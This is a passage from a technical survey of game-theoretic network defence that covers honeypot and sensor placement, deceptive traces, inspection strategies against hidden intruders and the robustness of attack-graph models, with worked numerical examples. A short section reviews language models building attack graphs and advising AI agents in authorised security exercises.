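The defender's total loss falls steeply over the first three honeypots and is lowest with six. After that, each new honeypot costs more than it saves. If honeypots cost half as much, the best number is nine. A defender who puts honeypots on random host types loses roughly twice as much as one who follows the model. When the defender has to run a fixed, larger number, the model's best choice is sometimes cheaper copies, which allow more successful attacks but still give a lower total loss.

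These results rest on invented figures, including attack costs drawn at random between 1 and 100, though Durkota and colleagues found the placements fairly robust to errors in those figures. The order of the first three honeypots is the more reliable finding because it follows from the network's layout.

### When the attacker doesn't know the original network

The assumption that the attacker knows which types contain honeypots is deliberately pessimistic. In *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2015) instead assume that the attacker knows only the total number of honeypots and has a rough idea of what the company's network might look like.

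In their smallest example, the attacker knows that the company has a database, a server and one more machine, which is equally likely to be a second database, a workstation or a second server. The defender adds one honeypot. If the attacker sees two databases and two servers, the company may have had two servers and added a fake database, in which case attacking a database hits a honeypot half the time. Or it may have had two databases and added a fake server, in which case both databases are real. The attacker has to weigh these possibilities by how often the defender would add that honeypot in each case.

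A fixed allocation is enough when the attacker knows the honeypot types, but otherwise the defender has a reason to randomise, because doing so can keep the attacker uncertain about the original network.

A later study by Durkota and colleagues, whose small attack graph appeared in the first section, applies the idea to a TV company. The network comes from a cybersecurity exercise that the Swedish Defence Research Agency ran in 2012. The attacker wants a studio machine worth 1,000 and knows most of the network, but isn't sure which of several PCs exist. One of the real PCs, adtv, is an attractive way in.

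With two honeypots, the defender makes two copies of the studio machine, at 130 each. With three, the defender's best strategy is to randomize, copying a firewall router, adtv and the studio machine with probability 0.75, and otherwise two routers and a different PC. If the attacker sees two machines called adtv, one of them fake, its best response is to attack one of them. If it sees only one, its best response is to attack the web server instead, even though a single adtv in this company is always real. The attacker doesn't know this, and in the networks the company might have had without adtv, the defender would often have added a fake one. The attacker therefore gives a single adtv a 0.65 probability of being a honeypot and avoids it as "too good to be true".

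The defender's gain depends on what it would have done with networks it doesn't own, which a real attacker can't observe. Unless the attacker knows that the company uses this kind of strategy, or has seen it at many similar companies, the attacker may just attack the one real adtv.

Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so Durkota and colleagues use approximations. One approximation makes the game zero-sum by ignoring the private costs of one or both sides, or by counting them against both. The Nash and Stackelberg solutions then coincide and can be found with a linear program. These strategies were often very close to the best ones. Strategies that assumed the attacker knew everything about the network could be much worse.

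People find such strategies hard to work out. The TV company study surveyed 45 people, including security company employees and attendees of a malware forensics seminar. Participants placed two honeypots in small networks to protect a target worth 1,000. The networks had two host types, which an attacker could break into 80% and 20% of the time. About 15% of participants came close to the optimal strategy and lost an average of 236 against an attacker who responds as well as possible. Another 26% defended each network separately, without exploiting the attacker's uncertainty, and lost 267. Those who always put both honeypots on the weaker host type lost 255. That simple rule did only slightly worse than the near-optimal strategies here, but the networks were tiny.

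### Changing the attacker's map

A defender can also mislead the attacker about the attack graph itself. *Harnessing the Power of Deception in Attack Graph-Based Security Games* (Milani, Shen and colleagues, 2020) combines ordinary protection with three kinds of deception. The U.S. Army, whose laboratory took part, lists these as camouflage, decoys and misinformation in *Army researchers showcase the role of deception at conference*.

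In the example network, when every unprotected step works and the defender has one perfect protection, the value of the game is 1/2. If the defender can hide the link from V to A, the attacker knows only the paths W-F and W-A, so the defender can stop every attack by protecting W every night. But if the attacker discovers the link while the defender still protects only W, every attack through V succeeds. By relying on the hidden link, the defender gives up the guarantee of 1/2 that randomising provides.

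Milani and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of deception and protection is at least NP-hard. They solve it with an integer program when the graph has layers and every edge leads from one layer to the next. For other graphs without cycles, they use neural architecture search, a technique developed for designing neural networks automatically. In their experiments, deception gave the defender a significant advantage on problems of up to medium size.

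### An intruder who is already inside

With honeypots, the attacker lacks information. *Cut-The-Rope* (Rass, König and Panaousis, 2019) studies the opposite case, in which the defender doesn't know where the intruder is. No alarm would reveal an intruder, so the defender assumes that one is already in the network and moving quietly towards the target.

The intruder leaves a backdoor on each machine to return through, and this chain of backdoors is the rope of the title. At fixed intervals, say once a day, the defender cleans one machine, for example by changing its passwords or reinstalling it. If that machine lies ahead on the intruder's route, cleaning it cuts the rope there, and the intruder has to stop at the machine before it. Between two cleanings the intruder takes a random number of steps, λ on average.

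The game measures the chance that the intruder reaches the target, whereas FlipIt, a well-known earlier game, measures how long each side controls a system. Rass and colleagues point out that an intruder who controls a power plant for a few minutes can do enormous damage, while one who spends months in a honeypot may do none.

The number of steps follows the Poisson distribution, so the probability of n steps is

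f(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

If the target is d steps from the intruder's starting point, and no inspection cuts the route, the formula for the intruder's chance of being at the target at the end of the interval is

f(d) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(d)).

If an inspection cuts the route, the chance is 0. The defender doesn't know the starting point and averages over all of them.

With λ = 2, the values of f for 0, 1 and 2 steps are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2. On the stretch from W through F to the database t in the example network, an intruder who starts at W therefore ends the interval at W with probability 0.2, at F with probability 0.4 and at the database with probability 0.4. For an intruder who starts at F, the ratio is 1 : 2, so the intruder reaches the database with probability 0.667.

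| Intruder starts at | Defender inspects W | Defender inspects F |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.4 | 0 |
| F | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.333 |

The defender should always inspect F. Inspecting W achieves nothing, because no intruder on this chain has W ahead of them.

In the formula, inspecting the machine where the intruder starts doesn't block the route, so the defender can't stop anyone who is already at F. If an inspection did evict the intruder, inspecting F would bring the average to 0. The formula also understates the risk from an intruder whose route stays open, because it leaves out the cases in which the intruder has time for more steps than the route needs. Somebody with time for three steps can surely manage two, and a Poisson number with a mean of 2 is at least 2 with probability 0.594, so 0.594 seems a better estimate than 0.4 for a two-step route. For the intruder at F,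 the corresponding figure is 0.865 instead of 0.667.

### The inspection mix

On a network with several routes, the defender again needs a linear program. Let the intruder start at s, W, V, F or A with equal probability and take the best route from there, knowing the inspection probabilities x but not today's choice. The database is one step away from F and A, two from W and V, and three from s. For three steps the formula gives 0.211. Let u(i) be the success probability of an intruder who starts at i. The program is:

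- Make the average of u(s), u(W), u(V), u(F) and u(A) as small as possible, such that
- u(F) ≥ 0.667 and u(A) ≥ 0.667
- u(V) ≥ 0.4 × (1 − x(A))
- u(W) ≥ 0.4 × (1 − x(F)) and u(W) ≥ 0.4 × (1 − x(A))
- u(s) ≥ 0.211 × (1 − x(W) − x(F))
- u(s) ≥ 0.211 × (1 − x(W) − x(A))
- u(s) ≥ 0.211 × (1 − x(V) − x(A))
- x(W) + x(V) + x(F) + x(A) = 1, with no x below 0.

The solution is to inspect F or A with probability 1/2 each, which leaves the intruder an average chance of success of 0.368. When every intruder came from the internet, splitting the probability equally between W and V, W and A, or F and A worked equally well. Here, an equal split between W and A leaves a chance of 0.408, and one between W and V leaves 0.448. Inspecting W or V does nothing against an intruder who is already past that node, so the best cut is the one closest to the target.

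This advice holds under both corrections above, because the best mix stays the same. The average falls to 0.234 if inspections also evict an intruder from the inspected machine, and rises to 0.497 if the Poisson probabilities count every case with enough steps. The model is therefore much more reliable for choosing where to inspect than for estimating how safe the network is.

Rass, König and colleagues (2023), in *Game-theoretic APT defense*, reached a similar conclusion when they varied λ. The intruder's chance of success changed a lot, but the recommended inspections hardly moved. In principle, λ is easy to calculate. An intruder who takes two steps a day against a weekly inspection has λ = 14. But nobody can count the steps of an intruder they haven't noticed, so it helps that the recommended inspections don't depend much on λ.

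Rass and colleagues compute the probability of inspecting each point as the minimax strategy of a finite game in which the defender chooses an inspection point and the intruder chooses an attack path. The 2019 version used a solution concept from games in which one player sends signals to the other, but they dropped it because a hidden intruder sends no signals.

They also add other patterns of movement:

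- If the defender inspects at random moments, at an average rate of λ_D, the number of steps between two inspections is n with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, where p = λ_D/(λ_D + λ).
- If exploits can fail, the intruder takes exactly n steps when the first n exploits on the path work and the next one doesn't. The probability is the product of the first n success probabilities and the failure probability of the next.
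- A fourth pattern combines random inspection times with exploits of different difficulty.

The tests used attack graphs of two industrial robots, a modular arm called MARA and a mobile transport robot called MiR100. The baseline was a defender who inspects every machine equally often, facing an intruder who takes the shortest or easiest path. The computed mix of inspections did considerably better in both cases. For MARA, it concentrated on the points just before the targets. Rass and colleagues remark that a security team might prefer to guard the outer perimeter, which would be a mistake if the intruder may already be inside.

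They also found an error in the older program, which had used three attack paths with links that weren't in the graph. Correcting it changed the most likely attack paths in the 2019 example but not the best inspection point. The defender's strategy is the more reliable result in any case, because a game can have several equilibria with quite different attack paths. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later based the game for their AI agents on this model.

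### What it costs to be observed

The intruder in Cut-the-Rope chooses a path without seeing where the defender is active. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* also assumes an unknown starting point, but lets the intruder scout the defenses before attacking. The defender places h perfect sensors, and the intruder may see the placement, have beliefs about it, or know nothing about it.

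The model describes the intruder with a Markov decision process whose state is the intruder's position and the number of steps taken so far. Intruders may choose a new direction at every node, but they learn nothing on the way except whether time has run out. The best policy against a placement they can see is therefore the shortest unprotected route. Its chance of success is the probability that there is time for at least that many steps, which the older formula understates. In the tests, the intruder takes an average of two steps per unit of time, and the defender returns at random moments, on average once per unit of time. A route of length L then succeeds with probability (2/3)^L, which is 0.444 for two steps and 0.132 for five.

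Each level of knowledge needs its own calculation:

| What the intruder knows | How to compute the placement |
|---|---|
| The placement | One integer program finds the placement and the intruder's best policy together |
| Uncertain beliefs about it | Draw many possible beliefs at random, compute the intruder's best policy for each, and find the placement that does best on average with an integer program |
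| Nothing | A linear program finds the best policy for an intruder who thinks all placements equally likely, and the defender tries every placement against it |

The average over random beliefs is an estimate, and its error can be reduced by taking more draws. For a given placement, about 740 draws are enough to put it within 0.05 of the true figure with 95% probability.

The defender's disadvantage from being observed varied with the network. On the transport robot, which has few routes and clear bottlenecks, it was zero. The placement method mattered much more. With five sensors, guarding the shortest path left the intruder a 0.167 chance of success, compared with 0.025 for the computed placement. Random placement left roughly twice the risk of the computed one.

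The third test network was Unguard, the deliberately vulnerable web application from the first section with four lines of attack. Here the three cases led to different placements and risks, though the differences appear only as plotted curves. The computed placements left the intruder a chance of success of about 0.375 with one sensor and 0.09 with five.

In the example network, seeing the defender's choice raised the attacker's chance of success from 1/2 to 1 when the intruder had to come from the internet and every unprotected step worked. The effect is much smaller in the inspection game above if the intruder is equally likely to start at s, W, V, F or A. If the intruder can see today's inspection, the defender's best fixed choice is to inspect A, which leaves an average chance of 0.389, compared with 0.368 when the choice is hidden. Most of the risk comes from intruders at F and A, who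 are past any inspection, and an intruder who starts at V has only one route. Knowing where the inspection is therefore helps only those who start at s or W.

The figures for the blind intruder depend on the assumption that this intruder believes all placements equally likely, and that the defender knows this and can work out the resulting route. On the example network, an intruder from the internet finds all three paths equally good. If the defender correctly predicts W-F, protecting W stops every attack, and being observed appears to raise the intruder's chance of success from 0 to 1. But if the intruder takes V-A instead, the attack always succeeds. A defender who can't predict the route is better off with the coin toss, and secrecy then lowers the intruder's chance of success by 1/2.

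The case with beliefs offers the defender something else, the chance to plant them. In the example with two short routes, through B and through C, and a longer one, the defender can leave traces which suggest that C has a sensor slightly more often than B. The intruder takes the route through B, where the defender has put the only sensor. (In the printed version the intruder takes the route that seems more heavily guarded, which contradicts the formula beside it. Swapping B and C in the false traces repairs the example.)

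Against misinformed intruders, a defender who plans for their false beliefs does at least as well on average as one who plans for fully informed intruders. The defender can still use the placement designed for informed intruders, and a misinformed intruder does no better against it than an informed one would. This holds only if the defender knows how the planted traces will shape the intruder's beliefs. An intruder who sees through the traces will use them as a guide to where the sensor really is.

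## Errors in the graph and in the assumptions about the attacker

A defender can plant false traces to mislead an intruder about the network, but the defender's own picture of it can also be wrong, because it comes from scans, estimated probabilities and guesses about what intruders want. Some of these errors do far more damage than others.

### What a minimax strategy guarantees

A minimax strategy puts an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. On the example network, that limit is 1/2 when every unprotected step works. No path gives the attacker a better chance, so the limit holds whether or not the attacker chooses rationally.

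The equilibrium guarantee holds only if the attacker uses a path in the graph, and if the attacker's steps are no more likely to work and the protections no weaker than the defender assumed. The attacker also must not learn which machine the defender randomly chose to protect that night, or get a second try after meeting the protected machine.

*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) explains that a defender gains nothing by departing from the equilibrium on a hunch about what the attacker will do, provided the attacker stays within the modelled attacks. Strictly, this applies to the ceiling on expected loss. A defender whose hunch is right can lose less than the ceiling, but one whose hunch is wrong can lose much more. The attacker's half of the equilibrium deserves less trust, since a real intruder is free to do something else.

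The hardest of these conditions to check is that the graph includes every attack. Durkota (2018), in *Game Theoretic Approach to Security Configuration Problems*, writes that the options open to real attackers "can never fully fit into one formal model".

### A link that the graph leaves out

Suppose a forgotten firewall rule lets anyone on the internet connect to the file server, F. The defender's graph has no link from s to F, but an attacker discovers the connection and can use an attack path that goes through F alone.

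A defender who randomises over F and A still stops half of all attacks by protecting F on half of all nights. One who randomises over W and V, or over W and A, never protects F, so the attacker always gets in. All three strategies were equally good on the defender's graph.

The same calculation works for other missing links. The table gives the attacker's best chance of success when the defender splits protection evenly among the machines named at the top.

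| Missing link | W, V | F, A | W, A | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| s to F | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| s to A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| V to F | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| W to t | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| V to t | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| s to t | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any other missing link is harmless here, because an attacker who uses it still has to pass through every machine on some path the defender already knows about.

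### Choosing among optimal strategies

Protecting F and A guards against unknown ways into the network, while protecting W and V guards against unknown routes from inside it to the database. The choice depends on which part of the graph the defender trusts least. A company that knows its database's connections well but has lost track of what it exposes to the internet should prefer F and A.

The pair W and A did best against an attacker who makes mistakes, but it is also the most fragile, because four of the six missing links in the table defeat it completely.

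Protecting each of the four machines with probability 1/4 limits the attacker's chance of success to 3/4, unless the missing link leads straight from the internet to the database. No strategy can guarantee a lower limit against the other five possible missing links, because some machine must be protected with probability 1/4 or less, and for each machine one of those links creates a path through that machine alone.

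The Cut-the-Rope game showed another reason to favour F and A, which is that intruders may already be inside. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that letting the intruder start anywhere implicitly allows for arrival by a route outside the graph. This covers a link into the network that the graph omits, but if the graph omits a link from W or V to the database, an intruder can still use it to get past a defender who checks only F and A.

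### Flaws that only the attacker knows

An undisclosed vulnerability acts like a link missing from the defender's graph. In *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks*, Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023) add one such link at a time to a simulated network with 20 nodes and 22 links. The defender places honeypots as if the link didn't exist. The attacker always takes the new path if it gives a higher payoff than every known path against those honeypots.

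With no hidden link, the attacker's expected reward was 153. The most damaging single hidden link raised it to about 400, and the tenth most damaging raised it to 307, while some links had no effect. The most damaging links opened paths to several targets or led to a point close to a target.

Sayed and colleagues then tried several remedies. Adding one honeypot in a random place caught hardly more attackers than adding none. Weighing each possible link by its probability and the damage it would do worked better. For a defender who doesn't know the probabilities, they set up a second game in which nature picks the worst flaw.

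They also recommend moving protection away from the targets towards machines that many paths share, which in the example network means W. The row for a link from W to t supports this advice, but the row for a link from s to F contradicts it, so the advice depends on where the unknown flaws are likely to be. In their tests, they ruled out some links in advance, including direct ones from an entry point to a target.

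The defence can also affect how often attackers leave the graph. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, an attacker can pay to develop a new route. The new route is worth its yield minus that of the best ordinary route, so better protection of the ordinary routes makes it more valuable. In one illustration, stronger detection cut the number of attacker types that could profit from ordinary routes from four out of ten to none, and raised the amount an attacker would pay for a new route from 0.82 to 1.12 in the model's units. The parameters are invented, but the direction of the effect follows from the argument.

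### Testing a generated graph against human attackers

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared the predictions of MulVAL, the graph-building tool described earlier, with what human attackers achieved. They knew of no earlier test under realistic conditions. The test used 199 machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations on a cyber range, a set of virtual networks built for exercises. A vulnerability scanner supplied MulVAL's list of flaws. Two professional teams then spent 48 hours trying to take over the machines with publicly available tools.

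| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker can gain full control | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Attacker cannot gain full control | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had marked as safe as one it had not. An upper bound computed from this graph would not have covered 34 of the 40 successful attacks.

On all 34 machines, the teams exploited a flaw that the scanner had missed. Adding the missed flaws by hand corrected only seven predictions. For the other 27 machines, MulVAL now predicted a break-in with limited rights, because it assumed that a flaw open to remote attackers never gives full control. Correcting that assumption as well made MulVAL predict all 40 successes.

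The 74 machines that MulVAL marked as vulnerable but the teams didn't take are weaker evidence against it, since failing to take a machine in two days doesn't prove it safe. The networks were unusually easy to attack, with some machines unpatched for a decade, but Sommestad and Sandström doubt that this explains the poor result, because scanners should find old and well-known flaws most easily. The exercise took place in 2012, and today's scanners may do better. It tested only the graph, and no defender used the graph to compute a strategy.

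A correct graph also goes out of date as people log in and out, so *Catch Me if You Can* gives each session link a start and end time. A defender who plans with last week's snapshot is missing links even if the scan was perfect.

### Graphs and advice from language models

Language models can build attack graphs from the logs of security tests. In January 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had five models do this for five exercises and compared the results with graphs drawn by experts. The models produced graphs of 6 to 15 nodes in under a minute each, while the experts needed 30 to 90 minutes. The models' graphs included 70% to 90% of the experts' nodes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may miss fewer nodes.

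Even 75% node agreement can be too low for a game. If a model finds three of the four machines on the example network but misses V, the defender sees only the paths W-F and W-A. The defender then protects W every night and expects to stop every attack, but every attack through V succeeds. Missing any of the other three machines has the same effect. Node agreement also doesn't measure links, so a graph with every machine but no link from s to F would score 100%.

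The models' graphs have no success probabilities, so the researchers use effort scores instead. Each score combines the number of messages, the amount of text and the computing cost between one point in the log and the next vulnerable point. (The paper describes higher scores as more effort, but its formulas give the highest scores to the shortest stretches.) The scores record how much work one AI agent did in one test. In one example, the attacker's chance of success at equilibrium is 3.5%, a figure useful for comparing plans but not the probability of an actual break-in.

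The researchers also tested whether a summary of the equilibrium helps an AI agent attack a practice target. They divided 44 runs on one target into three groups.

| Advice to the agent | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Equilibrium, in a fixed template | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Equilibrium, written up by a language model | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

The study's main result, a rise from 20.0% to 42.9%, compares two groups that both received equilibrium advice, worded differently. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

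Compared with the runs that had no equilibrium advice, the template added one success and the written-up version added four. Chance would produce a gap of four successes about one time in nine. Even if that gap is real, the equilibrium may not be the cause. No group received a language model's summary of the log without an equilibrium in it, so a good summary alone might have helped as much. The test would have needed that fourth group, and more targets, to separate the effect of the equilibrium from that of the summary.

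In two contests between teams of AI agents, with at most 25 matches per pairing, teams in which only the attacking agent received advice lost more matches than they won against teams without advice (43% lost and 33% won in one contest, 24% lost and 19% won in the other). Teams in which only the defending agent received advice won more than they lost in both contests. The researchers suggest that an advised attacker gets stuck on routes that no longer work. Alias Robotics, which employs most of the researchers, develops the agent software and the language model used in these tests, so an independent replication would be valuable.

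### When only the numbers are wrong

If the graph has every link and only its probabilities are wrong, the resulting loss is bounded. Suppose the defender's estimate of each path's chance of success against each allocation is within ε of the true value. A mixed strategy averages these chances, so the estimate of the attacker's best chance against it is also off by at most ε. The strategy that is optimal for the estimates is therefore at most 2ε worse than the one that is optimal for the true values. On a three-step path, an error of up to 0.1 in each step's probability changes the path's chance of success by at most 0.3.

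With the made-up step probabilities, the best mixture protects W with probability 0.526 and A with probability 0.474, and the defender expects a ceiling of 0.171. If the step from s to V actually works with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the ceiling for that mixture is 0.256. A defender who knew the true probability could have chosen a mixture with a ceiling of 0.207.

Durkota and colleagues tested how such errors affect their honeypot game on the small-business network. They drew the probabilities and costs of the attack steps at random, then gave the defender a distorted copy of these figures and of the rewards. The defender placed honeypots based on the copy, while the attacker acted on the original. They measured the defender's regret, the extra loss compared with the best placement, as a share of the loss the defender had expected, and averaged it over 100 runs.

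With six honeypots and errors of up to 30% in all the inputs, the regret was about 17%. With errors of up to 95% in only one kind of input, the regret reached about 80% for success probabilities and 30% for rewards, but stayed below 0.2% for attack costs.

Part of this ranking comes from the set-up. A 30% error could move a probability from 0.1 to 0.4, but a cost of 100 only to 130. Costs were also at most 200, against rewards of 1,000 to 5,000, so they rarely affected the attacker's plan. The result is still a useful reason to measure success probabilities first. It doesn't cover missing links, because every distorted copy kept the structure of the true graph.

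### Attackers with other aims or poor judgement

The ceiling on the example network limits the attacker's chance of reaching the database, but some intruders want something else. An intruder who wants to deface the company's website only needs to reach W. In the game, this is equivalent to adding a link from W straight to t, so a defender who protects only F and A never stops that intruder. An intruder who wants F or A still has at most a 1/2 chance of success under every optimal strategy for the defender.

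The predicted attack path also depends on how the attacker's gains grow with effort. The 6G model usually assumes that doubling the effort doubles the gain. If a target offers only a limited number of opportunities, extra effort there brings diminishing gains, and the attacker may prefer a more valuable target that is harder to reach. When *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* adds such limits, the attacker deviates from the basic model's predicted path in 13 of 25 settings.

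Other attackers have the expected aim but don't always choose the best path. *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker takes a path of utility U with probability proportional to exp(U/μ). The choice is nearly random when μ is large, and the probability of taking the best path approaches 1 as μ approaches 0.

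Let U be the path's chance of success, and suppose the defender protects W or A with equal probability. At μ = 0.5, the attacker takes path W-A, which always fails, 16% of the time and succeeds 42% of the time overall. At μ = 0.1, the attacker succeeds 49.8% of the time. A completely random attacker succeeds one time in three. Protecting W every night would do equally well against the random attacker, but a rational attacker would then always succeed. In this example, protecting each node half the time lets the defender benefit from the attacker's mistakes while still limiting any attacker's success rate to 1/2.

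On larger networks, planning for a particular kind of bad judgement by the attacker takes a lot of computation. Mai and colleagues show that the defender's problem is non-convex, and NP-hard even in the limit where the attacker is perfectly rational. They avoid listing the paths by working backwards from node to node, and the problem becomes convex if the attacker can pass at most one of the nodes that the defender can protect. Under some conditions, the solution to this simpler problem is close to the best one for the original.

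### Robust and Bayesian games

In a robust game, the defender chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result over a stated range of errors. For gradual hardening, this strategy is easy to compute. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* shows that the defender can shorten each path by the largest credible error in its length and then solve the same convex problem as before.

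In the example network with made-up probabilities and a hardening budget of 2, the step from s to V might work with any probability between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6, the path V-A has length 0.722, compared with 1.127 at 0.4. The robust defender puts 0.85 units on W and 1.15 on A, whereas a defender who trusts the 0.4 estimate puts 1.05 on W and 0.95 on A. The table shows the attacker's best chance of success.

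| Defender's plan | If the step works with probability 0.4 | If it works with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.188 |
| Robust | 0.154 | 0.154 |

The robust plan increases the defender's loss by 0.028 if the original estimate was right and reduces it by 0.034 if the step is as easy as the defender feared. Wider ranges add more to the loss. The method can be far too cautious because it assumes that every uncertain step on a path is at its worst for the defender at once. It also adds its margins only to paths on the defender's list.

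A Bayesian game instead gives each possible error a probability and minimises the average loss. Suppose the defender's graph omits a link from s to F with probability 0.1 and one from V to t with probability 0.05, never both, and the attacker knows which link, if either, exists. In the original game, with one perfect protection, the attacker's average success probability is 0.525 if the defender splits the protection between F and A, 0.55 if between W and V, and 0.5375 if across all four machines. The Bayesian defender therefore chooses F and A and accepts that every attack will succeed if the link from V to t exists. Spreading the protection over all four raises the average by only 0.0125 and limits the attacker's success probability to 3/4 if either link exists. That increase would be reasonable to accept if the two probabilities are guesses.

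Small errors in the probabilities a defender assigns to different types of attacker need not matter. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (2024) proves that there is a threshold, which depends on the payoffs, below which the total error leaves the defender's strategy robust, in the sense that the attacker cannot notice the error. In a particular game, however, this threshold may be very small.

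Accounting for missing links also takes computing time. A directed network with 20 nodes and 22 links has 358 places where a link could be missing and 63,903 pairs of such places, and each possibility changes the attacker's list of paths. Sayed and colleagues considered one flaw at a time to keep the game manageable and left combinations of flaws to future work.
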